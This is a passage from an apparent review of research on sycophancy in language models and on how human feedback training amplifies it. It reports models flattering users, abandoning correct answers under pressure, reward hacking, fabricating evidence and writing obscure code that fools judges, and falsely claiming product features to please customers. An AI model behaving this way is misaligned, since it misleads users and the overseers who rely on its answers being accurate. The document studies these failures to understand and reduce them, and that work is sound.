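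Sharma and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of replies to users who held one of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued convincingly for the mistake. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Because they were judging someone else's mistaken belief, the weaker preference reflects how hard it was to recognise the truth more than a wish to be flattered.

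A reply should agree with a user who correctly says that eight tablets is the limit. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong. They used a language model to judge how valid users' claims were and how far each reply agreed with them, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

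They analysed three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, annotators judge replies as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena holds votes by people who try out models on a public site. Community Alignment samples annotators in five countries to capture differing values. For each set, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The differences, in percentage points, were:

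| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement thus comes from cases where the user was right. In all three sets, the most common result was that the preferred and rejected replies agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data does not broadly teach models to flatter.

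In Chatbot Arena, the troubling exception, the difference was largest for claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid. It also grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when much did, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people who bring their own questions are more pleased to hear that they were right than annotators playing a role are. But the collections also differ in their models, questions and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

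Even when users are right in most of the training examples, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and may then do so when the user is wrong.

### Advice that people rate highly and act on

There is no answer key for advice about a dispute with a friend or partner. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 models with human replies and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or something illegal.

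The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. A 2025 preprint of the study reports that they also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people felt less need to make amends.

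These participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less inclined to do something most people would consider wise, whereas the crowd workers had only overlooked factual errors in the assertive answers. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and a person may be right not to apologise. But a company that trained on such ratings would reward replies that left users less willing to make up.

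### Choices that raters do not recognise

Feedback training treats each choice as evidence of a preference the rater already had. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold these preferences by adapting a method from psychology. In the original experiments, researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

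Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies. In four trials per person, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked why it was better. In 91% of these 200 trials, participants did not report the switch. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's name "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The reply shown in its place said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

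The experiment casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their labels. If people can defend either reply equally easily, a company can't find out whether they rewarded accuracy or confidence simply by asking them. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because in real annotation nobody switches the replies and the system records the original choice. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it, for instance in a questionnaire afterwards.

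There are signs that the choices themselves are unstable too. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When two replies are about equally good, either choice is reasonable, but small things such as length or tone can also decide which one people pick.

### What reward models pick up

A reward model could in principle average out the raters' mistakes. If some people believe a confidently stated error and others catch it, the majority may still be right. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned to judge helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from another AI model's judgements.

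The reward model scored replies to the same misconceptions that the crowd workers had seen. When the truthful reply told users they were wrong without explaining why, the model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. When the truthful reply included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

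The first comparison exaggerates the bias because only one reply contained an argument, and a reader may reasonably want reasons. The sycophantic replies were also exceptionally persuasive, since the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. An ordinary chatbot would seldom write anything so convincing, though a model under strong optimisation pressure might learn to.

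The researchers also tested what happens when a system relies on such scores. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks endorsed the mistake. A judge that always chose a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. Across all the misconceptions, picking by reward did reduce sycophancy, so the reward model favoured truth overall, but not strongly enough to reject most of the hardest misconceptions.

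The same reward model picked fewer sycophantic replies when the conversation began with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model could evidently distinguish truthful replies from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores suggested, because other qualities of a reply had outweighed some of what it could detect.

Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased, such as praising an argument more when the user said they liked it. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must have contributed too.

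Reward models may also have biases that raters did not give them. Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF to test the effect of reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing half the labels removes all information about what people preferred, yet it raised the correlation between a reply's score and its length from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that can't learn what people want apparently relies on length instead, even when length no longer predicts the labels.

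Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the problem either. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their imitation models with ChatGPT, its judgments followed the same pattern as the crowd raters'. Wu tested 15 language models as judges, showing each the reply it had chosen and then pressing it to change its choice. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model did so 91% of the time.

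### How large is the bias?

The studies use different scales, so no single figure compares the reward for looking right with the reward for being right. Sharma and colleagues' formula comes closest, because it estimates both from the same choices. In it, a feature that raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56% has a weight of about 0.24. Suppose the plain reply to the man with toothache gains 0.24 for being true, and the warm reply gains 0.24 for agreeing with his hopes. Raters would then split evenly. If the warm reply gains another 0.24 for its assurance, the plain one wins only 44% of the time. These are the largest weights the data allow, but the example shows how raters who value truth can still prefer a false answer that has several small attractions.

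This calculation also assumes that the rater has some sense of which reply is true. Hosking and colleagues' figures suggest that this assumption often fails. Crowd workers marked a factual error in barely a tenth as many assertive answers as the researchers did, so truthfulness could not have affected the crowd's ratings of most of the answers with errors. When the answers were cautious, the crowd found more than half as many errors as the researchers.

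People do reward substance when they can see the difference. Miroyan and colleagues ran a second test on a general chat site, where the same Google model answered either with or without web search. They hid the citations, so users could not tell which version had searched. On factual questions, users still preferred the version with search, whose answers tended to contain precise dates, names and figures. Across all questions, the two versions did about equally well.

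The instructions given to raters also matter. Some of Hosking and colleagues' workers went through a list of possible errors before they gave an overall score. Their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than those of workers who had not seen the list. A checklist can stop raters from ignoring errors they have seen, but they still need enough knowledge to recognise them.

An answer's style can also carry information about whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". When they reanalyzed only the cases in which such wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, since knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell them the right answer.

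There is less evidence for using expert raters than one might expect. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the experts who found many more errors than the crowd were the researchers who had designed it, and no independent group of experts took part. Among the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study, knowing the topic made no clear difference. On Search Arena, three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time when neither called a tie. Some of the disagreement may come from users' mistakes, but the experts may also have made mistakes, because only the person who asked a question knows what they meant by it.

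## How does training turn a rater's preference into a model's habit?

A rater who slightly prefers agreeable replies affects one comparison at a time. But training applies the reward learned from these comparisons to everything the model might write, so a mild preference can become a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but their central theorem holds for any trait of a reply, including a display of understanding.

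### The amplification theorem

Feedback training seeks a high average reward and penalises drift from the starting model. For any given question, one set of probabilities strikes the best balance between the two:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes a reply 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β = 2. A reply that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

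Now let g be 1 for replies that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The theorem gives the change in how common the trait becomes:

change in share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive when replies with the trait tend to carry more weight than replies without it. A trait that no rater cares about can therefore spread if it tends to occur in replies that raters like for other reasons.

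When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the theorem reduces to a simpler rule:

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where p is the share of replies that had the trait at the start. Under light training, then, the trait becomes more common if replies with it score higher on average. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the replies have the trait and almost vanishes when nearly all or nearly none do. A model that hardly ever endorses a falsehood gives light training very little to amplify.

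These formulas describe training that reaches the exact optimum. Real algorithms only approximate it, so the theorem predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's replies contain a display of understanding. Half of those replies are correct, compared with 70% of the rest, so 66% of all replies are correct. The reward model gives a reply one point if it contains the display and zero otherwise.

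At β = 1, replies with the display have a weight of 2.72 and the others have a weight of 1. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34, so the display's new share is 0.54 / 1.34, or 40%. The theorem gives the same answer, since dividing the covariance of 0.275 by 1.34 gives a rise of 20 percentage points. The rule for small β gives a rise of 16 points.

Accuracy falls to 62%, because 40% of the replies are now the kind that is right half the time and the other 60% are the kind that is right 70% of the time. It drops only because the chatbot gives more of the kind of reply that was already less accurate, and nothing in the reward penalises a correct answer.

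The table adds what happens when correctness also earns something:

| Reward for display | Reward for correctness | β | Replies with display | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 65% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 34% | 92% |

When correctness earns two points, the display still becomes more common, but the chatbot is right far more often. Among replies with the display, 88% are correct, up from half. The outcome depends on what else the reward model rewards, so evidence that raters like a sympathetic tone isn't enough to show that training on their choices will make a model less accurate.

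In this example, a reward of only 0.2 points for correctness keeps accuracy at 66%. Display and competence are then separable in the weaker sense, because display doubles while competence stays the same. The break-even point depends on how much less accurate the display replies were at the start, and it applies only if the reward model distinguishes correct replies from incorrect ones. If raters overlook most errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did, the reward for correctness may be close to zero.

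### From comparisons to a biased reward

The theorem takes the reward as given. To connect the reward to raters' preferences, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If both replies agree with the user, or both correct them, the pair can't directly teach a reward model whether to score agreement above correction.

Mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, taken over the mixed pairs that the starting model would produce. If raters choose the agreeing reply in a pair with probability P, the log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the difference in score between the two replies that would explain the raters' choices. If the bias is positive, agreement earns more reward on average, and light training makes the model more sycophantic.

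Very light training can make agreement rarer even when raters choose it in most mixed pairs, where one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects him. Suppose the man with toothache says he is sure that two more tablets are safe, and half of a chatbot's replies agree with him. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies reassure him gently, and raters choose each of these over a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten tell him to finish the packet, and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the mixed pairs. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the gentle replies and −4.60 for the reckless ones, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. Agreement therefore earns a lower average reward than correction, so very light training makes it slightly rarer.

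Stronger training reverses the direction. If all the corrections score the same, at β = 1 the reckless replies almost disappear, the gentle ones become more common, and the share of replies that agree with the man rises from 50% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with the opposite reversal, in which most corrections score badly but a few score extremely well. Light training therefore increases agreement, while strong training reduces it by favouring those few corrections.

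The rule also assumes that raters' choices fit a single scale of scores. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. In that case, a positive bias is guaranteed to favour agreement only if it is large compared with the error in fitting scores to those choices.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. The second reason should matter most when people judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that user feedback produces more sycophantic models than annotator feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for unwarranted agreement in Chatbot Arena, which fits the conjecture, but nobody has tested it by training models on both kinds of feedback on the same questions.

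### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and added either a hint of the user's opinion ("I think the answer is…") or a challenge to the model's first answer. They generated 128 replies to each prompt, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's view and 64 with a hidden instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

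On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with hints, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. On the remaining prompts, the correcting replies scored higher, so these reward models usually point training towards the truth.

Besides affecting agreement, the hidden instructions may have made the supportive replies warmer, more confident or longer. The researchers did not control for length or strength of feeling. Agreement is also not always an error in these data. For example, one of their prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

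Next, they checked whether the difference in reward predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Like training, this shifts the output towards high-scoring replies, but it doesn't change the model. If a fraction U of the model's replies score no higher than a given reply, selection multiplies that reply's probability by N × U^(N − 1). With N = 16, a reply at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times as likely, and a middling one is almost never selected.

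As predicted, on prompts where agreement had scored higher, a different model's selected replies became more sycophantic as N grew, and on the other prompts they became less so. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version from before the feedback training, but comparing two finished models cannot show why.

The theorem may help explain why two of Sharma and colleagues' experiments gave opposite results. Both tested whether models repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning but less common under best-of-N selection with the same reward model. The selection started from a different model, an earlier Claude trained only to be helpful. The theorem's covariance is calculated over the starting model's replies, so the same reward model can make a behavior more common with one starting model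 and less common with another. The experiments also used different prompts, which could explain the opposite results too.

### A penalty on agreement

If a reward favours agreement with false beliefs, developers can subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to training that would stop this kind of agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. They proved that the answer is to replace the reward r with

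r − λ × A,

where A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over the others. If agreement has no advantage, λ is zero and training goes ahead unchanged.

The same formula can limit any trait with a yes-or-no definition. In the worked example with two points for correctness, it sets the penalty on the display at 0.73. The display then stays at 20% of replies, and 93% of all replies are correct, so the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

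Real training is harder, because developers need to know which user beliefs are false and have a detector that recognises agreement. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply accepts the premise of a question. A model under strong optimisation pressure might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues derived this minimal penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of feedback training than a cruder one. The minimal penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the model had before feedback training.

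### Was the habit there already?

Models can be substantially sycophantic before feedback training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) described users and their views to Anthropic's models, then asked the models for their own opinions. Large base models, which have learned only to predict text, tended to repeat the user's view, and RLHF changed this very little. The researchers suggest that the models picked up the tendency from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

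Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased repetition of the user's opinion by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10%. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions, which involved no reward, increased it by 26% in the smallest model. Perhaps the models learned to do what users say without learning to distinguish an instruction from an opinion. The fine-tuned models even tended to agree that 1 + 1 = 956446 when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor said so. Without the user's opinion, all but the smallest rejected such sums almost every time.

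These results suggest that people blame feedback too readily. Pretraining and imitation can both produce sycophancy. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found little of it in ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although ChatGPT's training had included feedback.

But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on them in 2023. Feedback can also be the main cause in a particular system. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a deployed model whose behaviour got worse after the company gave too much weight to short-term preference signals.

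A recent base model may have picked up the effects of feedback indirectly, because its training text can include conversations with earlier chatbots. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their finished versions. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong guess, and counted how often each model abandoned a correct answer. Four of the base models abandoned correct answers less than 4% as often as their finished versions did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose developers had used earlier chat models to filter its training text and write some of it.

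### Why the measurements disagree

Three of the same researchers later found that the test's format explained much of the gap that had seemed, from those four base models, to come almost entirely from later training. The July experiment used a chat layout, with marked turns for user and assistant. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), published in October, reports that most base models rarely answer correctly in that layout even without a cue, so they have few correct answers to abandon.

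Researchers compared six pairs of base and fine-tuned models using plain text, which both kinds can read. In four pairs, later training made giving in to misleading cues significantly less common. In chat format, fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, was enough to make it give in as often as a fully fine-tuned model did. Learning to act as an assistant can evidently bring out a tendency that the base model already had.

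The last stage of training strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage used verifiable rewards, so a rater's preference for agreement can't directly explain the increase.

The term "sycophancy" also causes confusion because it covers at least two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured both in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. In one test, the user included a claim with the question ("I think the answer is B"), and in the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

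Every base model already shifted towards a claim included with the question, and it shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training made models much more confident in their answers, multiplying the preferred answer's lead over the runner-up by two to twenty. Since a model changes its answer only when the claim's influence exceeds that lead, a model may change its answer less often after this training and still be just as open to influence.

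Models mostly began giving way to objections after pretraining. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their correct answers, although one gave way on the answers it was least certain of. Every version with further training, starting with supervised fine-tuning, gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 family of open models, this behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

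This explains some of the disagreement, since Perez and colleagues tested opinions that came with the question, while studies that attribute sycophancy to later training often tested objections. But Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found both behaviours before post-training (the stages after pretraining) in most of 30 lineages, each running from a base model to a finished one. They used short moral accounts, such as one from a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves and then had the user dispute it. A model may give up a verdict written for it more easily than one of its own, so the two studies may have measured different things.

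Across 741 versions of these models, Huang and Cai found no general tendency for post-training to make yielding more common. It typically changed the probability of abandoning a verdict by 0.11, in either direction. But post-training largely determined which verdicts a model would abandon. For the finished models they examined most closely, the version from just after DPO predicted most of that pattern, and the base model predicted very little. A model's average score can therefore stay the same while users become able to sway it on different questions.

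OLMo 3 7B, another model in the study, became much more likely to yield to an opposing opinion before any feedback training, when developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. The extra probability of abandoning a verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps.

### Sycophancy without a preference for it

Results from the same model show that preference training can increase sycophancy without a preference for agreement causing the increase. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3 on factual questions it had answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

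The training comparisons did not favour agreement, as they would have to for Shapira and colleagues' account to explain the increase. The chosen replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time. A search of roughly 260,000 comparisons found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in.

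The difference came from which model wrote each reply. For about half the comparisons, the developers labelled a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without anyone judging the replies. The large model usually writes better replies, but it also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

Training on these comparisons alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training the model to imitate the chosen replies, without the rejected ones, raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. OLMo 3 had apparently learned the difference between the two writers from many small signs and applied it in a situation that the comparisons hardly covered.

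This result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem applies to any reward the model has learned, whatever its source, but it falls outside their mixed-pair rule, which concerns raters' choices between replies to the same prompt. Removing every comparison that rewards flattery might therefore leave a model just as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspect comparisons and saw little improvement. They suggest taking the chosen and rejected replies from models that give in to users about equally often.

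## Does feedback training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model can agree with users more often without getting better at convincing them of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing by having people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which, and checking their verdicts against an answer key. They reported a large effect, which they called unintended sophistry because nobody designed the training to produce it. Other researchers later found serious faults in the set-up, and part of the result now looks doubtful.

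### Two tasks and three rewards

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests per problem, all of which a correct program has to pass. Llama-2-7B first learned to imitate people's answers and arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B first learned to imitate correct programs. Both models, which have 7 billion parameters, then went through reinforcement learning with PPO.

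The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading questions. For programming, they used a hand-written reward for passing a problem's two simplest tests.

The judges of the reading answers were 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on tests of their own. Judges earned more when they were right, and no judge saw the same question twice. On 250 questions per task, the results before and after feedback training were:

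| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the Chatbot Arena reward. The false positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. With the reward built for the reading task, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

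The judges put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after feedback training. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after feedback training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible judges. With only ten programmers, though, the increase for programming is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

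### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before feedback training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it switched from defending answer A to defending B, or quoted irrelevant text. Both versions made up evidence, but judges found the trained version's inventions more convincing. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals by citing named economists and exact sums of money, and the judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained version also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice, so even judges who checked the text could be misled.

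Programs became harder to read after the training. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which are small named parts that each do one job. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed all four tests a judge had written, and the judge was certain it was correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. On another problem, the model's program from before the training passed 58.1% of the tests, and its program from after the training passed only 32.6%. The judge rejected the better program because its clear layout made a missing condition easy to spot, and accepted the worse one.

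The training rewarded something close to passing a judge's simple tests, so that part of the result follows from the reward's design. The loss of readability does not, because the reward did not depend on how a program looked.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained both models on correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for the right choice, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than it had under the original rewards. The reading model was no longer rewarded for explaining its answers well, and judges often said they were unsure. Judges of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the more persuasive errors.

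The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The classifier had almost perfectly recognised bad code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. On the feedback-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Such a classifier may therefore help raters less than its success on purpose-built models suggests.

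### The missing story

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. To build on the reading experiment, they first reran it with the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A model like this argues for whichever answer is listed under its usual letter. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already picked B 88.5% of the time.

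This may be because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and in 86 to 88% of cases it rated the shortened one insufficient to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could score whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check it against the passage.

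They then gave both models the full passages. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and they also had it reason step by step before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, on questions where guessing scores 50%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Their appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% over the training run, which may have started below chance because some replies were unfinished.

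Besides the full passages, the new reward model was given a prompt that instructed it to decide whether the answer was correct and labelled whether each quotation matched the story word for word. Votes on a chat site come with no such check. The run therefore shows that training on a learned reward can build real competence when the reward model can check an answer, but ordinary preference votes may achieve less.

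### A result that did not come back

If the missing text caused the reward hacking, the reward hacking should return when the text is removed again. Chandna and colleagues removed it, keeping the new model and the step-by-step prompting. Accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect, but the reward hacking did not return.

This run is a problem for both sides. It contradicts the critics' own summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The change of model or of prompting must also have mattered, but the critics did not test the two separately. They reply that the original result is fragile either way, because a newer model or a somewhat more realistic prompt is enough to remove it.

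The replication also defines reward hacking more narrowly than sophistry, since it requires correctness to fall as the reward rises. Suppose a model's guesses are still right only 50% of the time, but it learns to argue for them more persuasively. That wouldn't count as reward hacking, yet the model would mislead more people. The replication can't show whether this happened because it had no human judges.

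It did not repeat the other two settings either. The critics expect the reading reward built from judgements of the task to have the same fault, because that reward model never received the passages either, even in training. For programming, they found that the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage the dense style that judges found hard to follow. But most of the descriptions were complete, and whether a running program is correct does not depend on what the reward model knows, so these criticisms weaken the programming result less than the reading results.

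### Can a rater who sees nothing stand for one who sees little?

The LessWrong version of the critique (2025) includes a reply from the original authors. They say that flawed rewards were part of the design, and that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive anyone. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that shortening the text is common practice in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

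The point about raters has some merit. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they were allowed to look things up. Still, Wen and colleagues' judges had the passage, and someone with the passage and three minutes will catch some invented quotations, which a reward model without the passage cannot do.

Raters' limits also don't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. A company training a model to answer questions about long documents would be very unlikely to remove nine tenths of each document. Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard pipeline, and the critics say the paper never mentions these choices. One table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for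 shorthand.

The reading experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward has the information to tell right from wrong. Such situations do arise in real use. For example, the man with toothache might ask whether a painkiller is safe with his heart tablets but forget to say which tablets he takes. The model should ask, but a rater who doesn't notice the omission may prefer a confident yes.

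Xu offers a theory of why a small flaw in a reward can have such a large effect. If many different replies receive the same top reward, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly shift the best strategy from one kind of reply to another. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones creates such ties, and a slightly higher reward for quotations and statistics could then determine which arguments the trained model learns to make. Randomness in the trained model's choices makes the shift less abrupt. Xu interprets Wen and colleagues' result as an abrupt shift, but the judges in that study saw only the versions from before and after training, so the change may just as well have been gradual.

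### Half-truths from a model that has the facts

A model may also mislead people when it has the information they need. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this with an imaginary shop. The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In the experiment, a customer asks for a product with some feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices. The researchers varied what the table gave for the cheapest product and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

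| Table entry for the cheapest product | Claimed the feature before feedback training | Claimed it after |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model became slightly more accurate about products that had the feature and far less accurate about the rest. This happened because of when customers gave feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes training in which customers compared two services right after the conversation, before finding out whether the product met their needs. At that point, a customer is happier with an assistant that promises an 8K screen than with one that admits the product doesn't have it.

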